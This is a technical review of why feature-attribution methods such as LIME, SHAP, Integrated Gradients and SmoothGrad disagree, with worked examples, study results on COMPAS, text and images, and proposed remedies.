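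$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}, \qquad \text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{s \in T_a \cap T_b : r_a(s) = r_b(s)\}|}{k}$$

Sign agreement counts the shared features that have the same sign in both maps, and signed rank agreement counts those that also have the same position. The last two measures apply to a set of features that the user picks. Rank correlation is Spearman's correlation over this set, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs in the set that have the same order in both maps.

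Suppose a model predicts that a defendant is at high risk of reoffending. One method's top three features are age (+), prior offences (+) and sex (−). Another method's are prior offences (+), age (+) and race (+). The methods share two of their top three features, with the same signs but different ranks.

For the last two measures, suppose the user picks these four features, with race fourth in the first map and sex fourth in the second. Each feature's rank then differs by one between the maps, so the rank correlation is $1 - 6 \cdot 4 / (4 \cdot 15) = 0.6$. Four of the six pairs of features are in the same order in both maps.

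| Measure | Result in the example | Average for two unrelated maps of $d$ features |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 2/3 | $k/d$ |
| Rank agreement | 0 | $1/d$ |
| Sign agreement | 2/3 | $k/(2d)$ |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | $1/(2d)$ |
| Rank correlation | 0.6 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The last column assumes that plus and minus signs are equally likely. The column matters because a value such as 0.5 is no better than chance on one measure but well above chance on another.

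The same two maps disagree completely by rank agreement but look fairly similar by rank correlation. Rank agreement counts a feature only if both maps give it exactly the same rank. Krishna and colleagues also describe a softer version that gives partial credit to features whose ranks are close.

The result also depends on $k$, so a figure for the agreement between two methods means little unless $k$ is given. In the example, feature agreement is 0 for $k = 1$, because age comes first in one map and prior offences come first in the other. It is 1 for $k = 2$, 2/3 for $k = 3$ and 1 again for $k = 4$.

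### Records of defendants and borrowers

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, gradient saliency, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which makes 15 pairs. They used four datasets:

- COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, including age, race and number of prior offences. The label is whether COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program, rated the defendant as high or low risk.
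- German Credit has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants, labelled as good or bad risks.
- AG News has 127,600 sentences from news articles, labelled by topic.
- ImageNet is the same collection of photographs that many of the randomization tests used.

Krishna and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees on each of the first two datasets. They used an LSTM, an older type of network for text, on the news sentences and ResNet-18 on the photographs. That makes six types of model, as they state in the version published in 2024.

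Methods that rely on random sampling can disagree because they used too few samples. To prevent this, the researchers increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing much, or used far more than earlier work recommended. On COMPAS, KernelSHAP evaluated all 128 combinations of the seven features, so its Shapley values were exact.

On COMPAS, gradient saliency agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, for every measure, model and value of $k$. Each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the second. This split matches a difference in the formulas, since only the methods in the second pair multiply by the input or its distance from a baseline.

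The methods disagreed even on logistic regression, a simple model whose weights can be read directly. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with model complexity, because a complex model is harder to approximate and its features are harder to separate. In their results, agreement on the neural network was similar to or lower than agreement on logistic regression, but this compares only two types of model. The tree-based models add little evidence because they have no gradients, so only LIME and KernelSHAP could be compared on them.

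For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on some of the defendants. In the 2022 version of the study, 10 of the 15 pairs did. The models seem to have changed between the versions, because the test accuracies reported on COMPAS were 0.82 to 0.84 in the 2022 version and 0.73 to 0.79 in the published version.

This result is weaker evidence of disagreement than it sounds, because a pair of methods counts if its correlation is negative for only several defendants. With seven features, the correlation between two unrelated rankings is typically about 0.4 away from zero. Among roughly 1,500 test records, even two methods that usually agree will have a negative correlation on some. The average agreement for each pair is better evidence, and some pairs agree well on average.

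Feature agreement looked somewhat better than most other measures on COMPAS, but the researchers used the top five of only seven features, so any two sets must share at least three. The lowest possible value is therefore 0.6, and two unrelated maps would average 0.71.

Rank agreement is more informative because its chance level is 1/7 for every $k$. It fell as $k$ increased, so the methods agreed more about the most important features than about the ones below them.

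Agreement was generally lower on German Credit. Krishna and colleagues point out that 20 features can be ordered in many more ways than seven, so exact matches are less likely. The rank agreement expected by chance drops from 0.14 to 0.05, so some of the gap between the datasets would appear even if the methods were equally consistent on both.

### News text

The news sentences average about 44 words, and each word is a feature. Krishna and colleagues set $k$ to 11, a quarter of that length, and so compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1, which means the two lists had at most about one word in the same position.

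Rank agreement can be low even when two methods choose nearly the same words. Suppose two maps have the same order, except that the twelfth word in the first map comes first in the second. Each of the first map's top eleven words is then one place lower in the second, so rank agreement among the top eleven is 0. Yet the maps share ten of their top eleven words, and their rank correlation over the whole sentence is 0.99.

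The other measures show moderate agreement. Gradient saliency and gradient times input had a feature agreement of 0.61, well above the 0.25 expected by chance. These two methods disagreed strongly on COMPAS, so methods that agree on one type of data may disagree on another. Rank correlations between the gradient-based methods were high. Integrated Gradients agreed least with the others in this group, but still more than it did with LIME or KernelSHAP.

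LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was between 0.2 and 0.4. Krishna and colleagues found that, of the six methods, LIME agreed most with the others on both text and records, but that doesn't necessarily make it the most faithful.

Near-tied scores can also lower the rank correlation between two methods that agree on the important words. Suppose only four words in a 44-word sentence affect the prediction, and both methods rank those four highest and in the same order. The other 40 words get scores close to zero, and each method orders them arbitrarily. The expected rank correlation is then only 0.25.

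KernelSHAP's correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 are in this range, but near-ties among unimportant words can't fully explain the disagreement. In this example, rank agreement over the top eleven would be about 0.38, far above what Krishna and colleagues measured, so the methods must also have differed near the top of the list. Reporting the gaps between scores as well as their order would show whether a swap between two words reflects a real difference.

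In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues had already compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, two versions of SHAP and maps based on attention weights, using two types of neural network trained for language tasks. In most cases, none of the methods agreed.

Earlier studies commonly judged attention weights as explanations by computing their rank correlation with an established attribution method, treating a high value as evidence for attention and a low value as evidence against it. If the established methods don't agree with each other, the result depends on which one the researcher picks as the reference. Neely and colleagues concluded that rank correlation with another method does not measure the quality of an attribution map.

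These studies tested classifiers that assign each text one of a few labels. A large language model makes a new prediction for every word it writes, so comparing methods would involve a separate map for each prediction. The figures for news topics may not apply to such models.

### Photographs

The photographs gave both the highest and the lowest agreement in the study. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments of each photograph, based on object outlines that people had marked in the PASCAL VOC image collection. The two methods had a rank correlation of 0.90, a feature agreement of 0.95, and a signed rank agreement of 0.82, even though that last measure is the strictest.

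The gradient-based methods, which scored individual pixels, agreed very little. The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, about what Adebayo and colleagues found between gradient maps and random noise.

Krishna and colleagues infer that disagreement may depend on whether a method scores segments or pixels. Their comparison can't establish this, because LIME and KernelSHAP scored segments while the gradient-based methods scored pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP are also more alike than most pairs, since both switch segments on and off and fit a linear model to the results. A fairer test would add up the gradient-based methods' pixel scores within each segment and compare all six methods on the same segments.

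A rank correlation near zero also doesn't mean that two maps highlight different parts of a photograph. Suppose a bird covers 10% of the image and both maps give their largest absolute scores to the bird, but the pixels are ranked in random order within the bird and within the background. The rank correlation is then 0.27 on absolute scores, but about 0 on signed scores if the signs in the two maps are unrelated.

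Krishna and colleagues define rank correlation without specifying whether to rank signed or absolute scores, so the correlation of 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad could mean either that the two methods highlight different regions or that they highlight similar regions with unrelated signs. Only the first would be a serious conflict for someone who wants to know whether the network used the bird or the branch.

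More recent measurements avoid this problem by comparing regions. Somani and Prasad's *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (2025) computed maps for a ResNet-50 with a wider range of methods, including Grad-CAM, LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients. It measured how much the highlighted regions overlap using intersection over union, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. This ratio is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that don't overlap.

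On PASCAL VOC, the ratio was often below 0.4 for Grad-CAM and LIME, and similarly low for other pairs. When two regions of equal size have a ratio of 0.4, 57% of each lies inside the other. If each region covers a fifth of the photograph and their positions are unrelated, the ratio is about 0.11. Two methods with a ratio just below 0.4 therefore disagree substantially, but much less than they would by chance.

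Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the shape of the highlighted areas. Grad-CAM marks a coarse patch, Integrated Gradients gives thin lines and scattered dots, and LIME and KernelSHAP colour whole segments, which often include background. If all the pixels that Integrated Gradients highlights lie inside Grad-CAM's patch but fill only a third of it, the ratio is 0.33, even though both methods highlight the same place. The ratio also depends on the score threshold for counting a pixel as highlighted, which has to be chosen, much like $k$.

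Somani and Prasad add that LIME and SHAP can each give different maps when the random seed changes. Some of the measured disagreement between two methods may therefore come from variation between runs of the same method. A researcher can check this by running each method twice with different seeds and comparing its two maps before comparing the methods with each other.

Engineers sometimes train a model to outline objects using attribution maps from an image classifier instead of outlines drawn by people. The choice of attribution method then determines the training data, so conflicting maps can do direct harm. Compared with the true outlines in PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM's regions had an average ratio of 0.70, Integrated Gradients' 0.55, LIME's 0.46 and KernelSHAP's 0.40. These figures do not rank the methods by faithfulness, since a faithful map may cover only part of an object.

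Somani and Prasad treat agreement between methods as a sign of stability. They reason that a region is probably important if several different methods highlight it, but may be an artefact if only one does. This argument is reasonable when the methods work differently, but weaker when they share a flaw. For example, Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet both tend to outline the same object whatever class the user asks about, so their agreement adds little evidence.

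### How people choose between conflicting maps

Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study with 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each participant saw five pairs of maps. The maps in a pair came from different methods and showed the scores of all seven COMPAS features for the same defendant, whom the neural network had rated high risk. Participants said how much the maps agreed and, if they saw any disagreement, which map they would rely on.

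Participants thought the maps mostly disagreed in 50% of cases and completely disagreed in 18%. Everyone who compared gradient saliency with SmoothGrad thought the maps agreed at least to some extent, while everyone who compared gradient saliency with Integrated Gradients thought the two disagreed. These judgments match the measured results for these pairs.

The total of 68% depends on which defendants the researchers picked, so it doesn't estimate how often methods disagree in practice. They describe their selection inconsistently, writing in one place that they chose the examples to show various levels of agreement, and in another that they chose the defendant with the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods. If the second account is right, typical maps would disagree even more than the ones participants saw.

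When the maps disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was one of the two options, and gradient times input only 7.0% of the time. This preference for KernelSHAP was stronger in industry (80%) than at universities (60%). In 38% of cases, participants answered "it depends", for instance because they wanted more information or would ask an expert.

The most common reasons had little to do with the model:

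| Reason for the choice | All | Universities | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method has better theory or a more recent paper | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| The map matches intuition better | 32% | 40% | 26% |
| LIME and SHAP suit tables of records | 23% | 7.5% | 26% |

Participants who chose KernelSHAP mostly said that it suits tabular data or that they knew it better. Only 14% of the reasons they gave were that it is a better method overall. Familiarity is a poor reason to choose a method, since a method can become popular without being faithful.

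Relying on intuition is riskier, because people tend to choose the explanation that seems most plausible. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might be a sign of bias in the data. Someone who preferred an explanation based on prior offences and length of stay, because these seem like proper grounds for a risk score, could miss that warning.

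Participants in the study had short descriptions of the methods and links to the original papers, but they could not query the network or change a feature to see what happened. Their answers therefore show which methods they trust by default, and may not show what they would do with more time and access to the model.

Participants' accounts of their work suggest that access does not help much. Of the 20 who had used attribution methods before, 19 answered questions about disagreement. Fourteen of them (74%) had encountered it in their daily work, and three of the other five said they had not really paid attention to it.

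Of these 14, seven chose between methods by personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite or the one with the best-documented software. Another five did not know how to resolve the conflict, and some hoped that researchers would provide guidance. These 12 people are the 86% that Krishna and colleagues highlight in their summary, so that figure is a share of the 14, not of all 25 participants. The remaining two said they would try to measure which map was more faithful.

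## Why attribution methods disagree

Two attribution maps of the same prediction can differ because the methods measure different quantities or because one method's scores vary from run to run. More computing time reduces the variation between runs but doesn't change what the methods measure, so users have to decide which quantity they need.

### One model, four correct maps

Take the model $f = 2a + b$ at the input $a = 1$, $b = 10$, where the output is 12.

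| Method | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 2 | 1 | $a$ |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 10 | $b$ |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 2 | 10 | $b$ |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 9) | 2 | 1 | $a$ |

Every score in the table is correct. Suppose $b$ is an applicant's years of work experience. Her ten years add 10 points to the output compared with having no experience, but only 1 point compared with having nine years. The gradient is also 1, but it measures how much one more year would add.

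The user can choose the baseline to suit the decision. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) suggest in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that a rejected loan applicant may want to know only about things she can change. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant but differs in the other features, age gets a score of zero and the method assigns the whole difference in output to the other features.

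When a model is curved, an input can contribute a lot to the output even where the gradient is zero. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. A person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, so the SHAP score is 2, while the gradient is 0. Her value of $x$ raised her output above the average, but if she took the positive SHAP score as advice to increase $x$, her output would fall.

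Methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi compare Integrated Gradients with Baseline Shapley, which computes Shapley values with absent features set to fixed baseline values. For $f = (x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, and Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. Both pairs add up to 216, as completeness requires. The results differ because Integrated Gradients increases both features together along a straight line, whereas Baseline Shapley switches them on one at a time.

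Even a single method can give conflicting scores when the user changes which output it explains. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the signs of Shapley values and the most important feature can change depending on whether the values explain a classifier's probability, its log odds or its final decision. Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". Suppose a model with one feature gives three applicants log odds of −8, −1 and 3, which correspond to probabilities of about 0%, 27% and 95%. The middle applicant is above the average log odds of −2 but below the average probability of 41%, so her only feature has a SHAP score of +1 for log odds and −0.14 for probability.

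### Moving the zero point

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested whether a map depends on how the input is written down. They added a constant $m$ to every input and adjusted the constant term $c$ of the network's first layer to cancel it:

$$w \cdot (x + m) + (c - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + c$$

All later layers receive the same numbers as before, so the two networks give the same output for every image. Their gradients are also the same, but the maps from gradient times input changed, and so did those from Integrated Gradients when the baseline stayed at zero.

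If we record work experience in the example above as years beyond nine, $b' = b - 9$, the model becomes $f = 2a + b' + 9$. The applicant now has $b' = 1$, and the output is still 12. Gradient times input now gives (2, 1) instead of (2, 10), so $a$ replaces $b$ as the top feature. Changing the zero point has the same effect as moving the baseline from 0 to 9 years.

Kindermans and colleagues regard this as a sign of unreliability, since the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Sundararajan and Najmi agree that units and zero points shouldn't affect the scores, so the map for a model that uses temperature should be the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. They show that Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley meet this requirement if the user converts the baseline along with the input. In the example, zero years becomes $b' = -9$, and the score of $b'$ is again 10. Gradient times input has no adjustable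 baseline, so it can't be repaired this way.

This is a good defence of the formula, but many users never choose a baseline. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) describes using a vector of zeros as standard practice. Zero stands for the average record if someone has standardised the features by subtracting their averages, but otherwise it may stand for a person aged 0 with no income. Standardising the features, a routine step in preparing data, can therefore change what the map compares the applicant with.

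Gradient saliency passes the shift test, but it depends on each feature's units. If income is measured in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, its gradient is a thousand times larger, and income may move to the top of the map. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients don't have this problem, because the feature's value shrinks by the same factor, which cancels the larger gradient.

### SHAP and a feature the model ignores

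SHAP users also have to choose a value function. As in the first section, values for the missing features can come from people who share the known feature values (the conditional version) or from randomly chosen people (the interventional version).

Let $f = a$, and let $b$ always equal $a$. Both are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the input is (1, 1).

| Known features | Conditional value | Interventional value |
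|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a$ | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first raises the value by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each feature scores 0.25 on average over both orders. In the interventional version, $b$ never changes the value, so $a$ scores 0.5 and $b$ scores 0.

The conditional version is supported by the fact that a model can use information about a feature without taking that feature as input. Kumar and colleagues give the example of redlining, where lenders refuse people from certain neighbourhoods and thereby discriminate by race. A model whose only input is the postcode would give race an interventional score of zero. If race helps to predict the postcode, the conditional score for race would generally differ from zero, and could be positive or negative.

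Sundararajan and Najmi argue the opposite, because an auditor who sees a score for race may wrongly conclude that the model uses it. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. Conditional SHAP also gave nonzero scores to the other seven, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

Their calculation also handled rare values poorly. They estimated each conditional average from the patients whose known features matched exactly. If no two patients share a value for any feature, any single feature identifies the patient, so all ten features get the same score. Treating similar values as matches helped, but the scores then depended on how similar the values had to be. A better model of the data could reduce this estimation error, but unused features would still get credit, because that follows from the definition.

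Conditional scores also depend on which columns the analyst includes. In the lender example from the first section, income scored 7 points and age 3. If the analyst adds a column for year of birth, which contains the same information as age, a formula that Kumar and colleagues derive gives income 8 points and age and year of birth 1 each. Together, age and year of birth now score one point less than age did alone, although the predictions are the same. Including a duplicate of a protected attribute in an audit could therefore make that attribute look less important.

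Knowing which feature causes the other can resolve some of these cases. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. This gives the full 0.5 to whichever of $a$ and $b$ causes the other. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a serious limitation.

The interventional version has a different weakness. To find the value of knowing only $b$, it runs the model on $a = 0$, $b = 1$, a combination that never occurs. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with a third feature that is always the product of the first two. Filling in that feature at random almost always breaks this relationship, so the scores depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

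A second model, $g = b$, gives every real person the same output as $f = a$. Conditional SHAP gives both models the same scores, while interventional SHAP gives all the credit to $a$ in $f$ and to $b$ in $g$. An engineer who wants to know which column the model reads needs the interventional scores, but they are the wrong choice for someone who wants to know what information the output carries. For models made of decision trees, Sarpong and Commey recommend using interventional SHAP by default and discussing the conditional version when features are closely related.

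### Noise within one method

LIME and KernelSHAP usually run the model on a random sample of altered inputs, so two runs can rank the same features differently. Suppose LIME makes 1,000 copies of a photograph, keeps each patch with probability one half and weights all copies equally. Its linear fit misses the model's output by a standard deviation of 0.1. The random error in each coefficient then has a standard deviation of about

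$$\frac{2 \times 0.1}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.006$$

If two patches would have coefficients of 0.020 and 0.015 with unlimited samples, LIME ranks them in the wrong order in about 29% of runs. This falls to 13% with 4,000 samples and to about 1% with 16,000. Ranking patches reliably takes many more samples when their scores are nearly equal than when they clearly differ.

The same happens when a program estimates Shapley values from randomly chosen orders. In the lender example, a single order gives income either 4 or all 10 points and gives age the rest, so age ranks above income half the time. With ten orders, age ranks above income about 1% of the time.

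Sarpong and Commey advise researchers to report the number of samples, the random seeds and the spread between runs, and to compare the scores with those from a much larger sample. Krishna and colleagues used enough samples to keep sampling noise small, so it is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement they found.

### Each method as a local approximation

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes eight attribution methods, including the six that Krishna and colleagues compared, as ways to fit a simple model to a complicated one. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use for the fit (the neighbourhood) and how they measure its quality (the loss). Some match the complicated model's outputs, and others match its slopes.

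SmoothGrad, for example, adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ to the input and looks for the list of weights $w$ closest to the model's gradients there:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla f(x + \varepsilon) - w\big\|^2 \quad \Rightarrow \quad w = \mathbb{E}\,\big[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)\big]$$

The solution is the average gradient, which is what SmoothGrad computes. As the noise shrinks to zero, it becomes gradient saliency.

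| Method | Neighbourhood | What the fit matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Inputs extremely close to the original | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Noisy copies | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | Copies scaled down very slightly | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Copies scaled down by any amount, as far as zero | Slopes |
| LIME | Copies with some features off, weighted towards the original | Outputs |
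| KernelSHAP | Copies with some features off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients use slopes with respect to the factors that scale the features, so each feature's value appears in its score.

Han and colleagues also prove that if the simple model can't reproduce the complicated one everywhere, a fit that is accurate in one neighbourhood must have a large error in some other neighbourhood. They call this a no-free-lunch result. For example, the line $2x - 1$ touches the curve $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$ and is off by only 0.01 at $x = 1.1$, but by 4 at $x = 3$. Every straight line misses this curve by at least 1.125 somewhere between 0 and 3. A method that fits well near the input may therefore predict poorly what happens when a feature is removed.

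The result gives no reason to prefer one neighbourhood to another. Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method that exactly recovers the model when the model is simple. For continuous features, this favours gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that uses continuous noise. On $f = 2a + b$, these return the coefficients (2, 1). For features that are either on or off, it favours LIME, KernelSHAP and leaving out one feature at a time.

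Koenen and Wright (2024) argue instead, in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, that a good method's score for each feature of a linear model should be proportional to the feature's coefficient times its value, or times the difference between its value and its average. They therefore reject gradients as the correct answer for methods that divide an output among the features. Their standard is better for an applicant who asks what her ten years of experience contributed, while Han and colleagues' standard is better for someone who wants to know how the output responds to small changes.

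### Simulations with known effects

Koenen and Wright generated data from formulas in which each feature's effect was known, trained neural networks on the data and compared the maps with the true effects. The outcome was a sum of separate effects plus noise:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 g(X_1) + \dots + \beta_p g(X_p) + \varepsilon$$

The function $g$ was linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous, and other simulations used categories. For each feature, the researchers correlated its scores with its true effects $\beta_j g(X_j)$ across 1,000 test records. They used 12 features and repeated each setting 200 times.

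Gradient saliency and SmoothGrad did badly. For a linear effect, they gave nearly the same score to every record, whatever the feature's value, so their scores could not reflect how much the feature contributed to each prediction. Gradient times input did well on linear effects but worse on the others. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did consistently well when the baseline was the average record, and so did methods that approximate Shapley values. With a zero baseline, their results depended on how the researchers scaled the data.

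Another simulation reversed part of this ranking. Only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, and the researchers counted how many of those were among the ten with the largest absolute scores. Gradient saliency was now nearly perfect on linear effects. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with an average baseline had matched the Shapley-based methods before, but now had clear weaknesses. They can give an important feature a small score when a person's value is close to the baseline, even though the feature's gradient stays large. Methods that approximate Shapley values by averaging over many baselines were the most reliable overall.

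Koenen and Wright conclude that methods disagree mainly because they use different baselines. On COMPAS, they again found that methods ranked features differently for the same defendant. But excluding the plain gradient methods, each feature's scores were highly correlated between methods across defendants. A change of baseline can produce this pattern. In $f = 2a + b$, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 9) lowers everyone's score for $b$ by 9, so the old and new scores have a correlation of 1 across people, even though the top feature changes for the applicant with ten years of experience.

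Baselines explain part of the disagreement well, but the simulations can't establish that they are the main cause in general. The simulations had no correlated features, so conditional and interventional SHAP could not differ. They also had no interactions, where one feature's effect depends on another, so the choice of path had less effect on the attributions. A high correlation between methods across defendants is also little help to a defendant for whom the methods rank different features first.

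The simulations also compared the maps with the formula behind the data, which the networks had learned only imperfectly, so a map that accurately showed a network's mistake would score lower. When the formula had effects that changed in sudden jumps, the networks explained about 57 to 60% of the variation in the outcome.

### Averaging the maps

If methods conflict, a user might average their maps. Averaging repeated runs of LIME reduces sampling noise because every run estimates the same scores. Averaging Integrated Gradients over many baselines gives each feature's average contribution compared with those baselines.

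An average over different methods is harder to interpret. If each map of $f = 2a + b$ is scaled so that its scores add up to 1, the average of gradient saliency and gradient times input gives $a$ 42% and $b$ 58%. Adding Integrated Gradients from the baseline (0, 9) changes the split to 50% each. The average may be more stable than a single map, but it depends on which methods the user included and no longer measures either sensitivity or contribution.

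### Training a model so that its maps agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, changed the model instead. During training, they rewarded a neural network both for accurate predictions and for agreement between its gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients maps:

$$L = (1 - \lambda)\, L_{\text{task}} - \lambda \big[\mu \, s + (1 - \mu)\, p\big]$$

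Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual prediction error, $s$ is the rank correlation between the two maps and $p$ is the ordinary correlation between their scores. Training makes $L$ as small as possible, so a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on agreement. (The published formula has a plus sign before $\lambda$, which would reward disagreement, but the paper's description makes the intention clear.)

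They tested this on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. On California housing data, the share of feature pairs that gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods not used in the training. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it rose from 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 79%. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and the networks remained more accurate than a linear model.

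Agreement between maps is worthless if they no longer reflect the model, so Schwarzschild and colleagues tested for this by adding random features with no predictive value. On the electricity data, LIME put at least one of them in its top five 11.8% of the time after ordinary training and 9.1% after training for agreement. A random ranking would do so over 98% of the time. The maps therefore still separated useless features from useful ones, but the test doesn't show whether they ranked the useful ones correctly.

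The networks trained for agreement were also closer to linear, so the slope at the input was probably closer to the average slope along the path to it. Some of the gain in agreement may therefore be real, because different measurements of a simpler model give more similar results. But linearity alone wasn't enough, since weight decay, another training technique, made the networks similarly linear and barely improved agreement. This is consistent with the example $f = 2a + b$, which is perfectly linear and still has conflicting maps.

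This remedy doesn't resolve the conflict for a model already in use, because the new maps explain a different model. A bank that retrained its network after rejecting an applicant would still have to explain the old network's decision. Schwarzschild and colleagues also left open whether people make better judgments with the retrained models.

### Reporting the choices

Sarpong and Commey's remedy, proposed in 2026, is a checklist for studies that use attribution maps. Its ten items cover:

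- the model and the exact output explained;
- what counts as a feature, and how the map is displayed;
- the baseline;
- the value function, or the way inputs are altered;
- the path or sampling design;
- the axioms the method satisfies;
- the number of samples, random seeds and numerical error;
- the result of a randomization test;
- a measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
- known weaknesses that apply to the case.

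They also give a procedure for comparing two conflicting maps. The researcher first checks that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their value functions and baselines, and measures each method's numerical error against a run with more samples. The researcher should report a substantive disagreement only if all of these match.

Following the checklist would have prevented most of the confusion in the examples above. If a report gives the baseline as nine years of experience, the reader knows what a score of 1 means. But a lender can't use the checklist to decide which baseline is fair to an applicant, and two careful reports can still rank her features differently. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal rather than an agreed standard.

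They go further and claim that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and way of altering inputs. This is too strong. In the saturation example from the first section, the gradient is 0 and Integrated Gradients gives 1. An engineer who knows what each method measures can infer from this difference that the feature raised the output and that the output has since levelled off.

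### Agreement without correctness

When two methods estimate the same quantity in different ways, agreement is good evidence that they calculated it accurately. For example, if sampled Shapley values match the exact ones, the number of samples must have been large enough. When methods measure different quantities, agreement shows that a conclusion doesn't depend on the choice between them. A lender who finds that income ranks first with several reasonable baselines can worry less about which baseline to use.

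Neither kind of agreement rules out an error that the methods share. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminate on a protected attribute when given realistic records, but not when given the artificial records that LIME and KernelSHAP create. Both methods can then give a harmless feature the top score, so an auditor who took their agreement as confirmation would approve a discriminatory model.

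Koenen and Wright's simulations show the same problem without any deception. Gradient saliency and SmoothGrad scored linear effects similarly, but neither tracked how a feature's contribution varied between records. The researchers could detect this failure only because they knew the true effects.

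## Planted shortcuts that the tester knows about

Researchers who simulate data know the correct scores because they wrote the formula behind the data. Nobody has such a formula for photographs or film reviews, but a researcher can plant a signal in them and so know at least one thing that the model relies on. The test has four steps:

1. Add a signal that predicts the label, such as a watermark on every photograph of one class.
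2. Train a model on the altered data.
3. Verify that the model relies on the signal.
4. Compute attribution maps and measure how much of the scores falls on the signal.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of a cancer centre that stamps the time on its X-rays. Its patients have cancer far more often than those of a general hospital, so a network trained on images from both may learn to rely on the stamp. Developers who already suspect this can compare predictions with and without the stamp. They need an attribution map for the signals they haven't thought of, which is a harder case than the tests in this section. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that methods that reveal a suspected signal often do poorly at revealing an unexpected one.

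Planting a signal avoids the weakness of tests that check whether a map highlights the object. A faithful map of the wolf classifier would fail such a test, and an unfaithful map can pass it. For example, *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) describes a network that recognises a baseball bat by the hitter and the glove. A map that marked the bat would pass, but it would be wrong about what the network used. High accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the network can label the image correctly without using the bat.

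### Birds on the sky, dogs in the bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. They pasted every bird onto a photograph of the sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. To verify that the network had learned the shortcut, they showed it skies and forests without animals, and it gave the matching label 97% of the time.

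They then used SSIM to compare the maps of 15 methods with two masks on 190 images. The strict mask gives the whole background a score of 1 and the animal a score of 0. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on it, and Integrated Gradients scored highest. The other two, VarGrad (which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the image) and a squared version of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08. The relaxed mask weights the strict one by the map that the same method gives for the background alone. On this mask, every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98. Random noise scored about 0.000003.

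Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods detect the planted background. Results on the relaxed mask are weak evidence for this, because a method that ignored the network would also do well on it. An edge detector, for example, marks the bamboo the same way whether or not a dog is in front of it. The strict mask is a fairer test, but noise is easy to outperform, and a network trained on ordinary backgrounds would make a better comparison.

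The same study tested other faults, including wrong labels. The researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared each mislabelled image's map with its map from a network trained on the correct label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods, so a developer could not have found the wrong labels from the maps.

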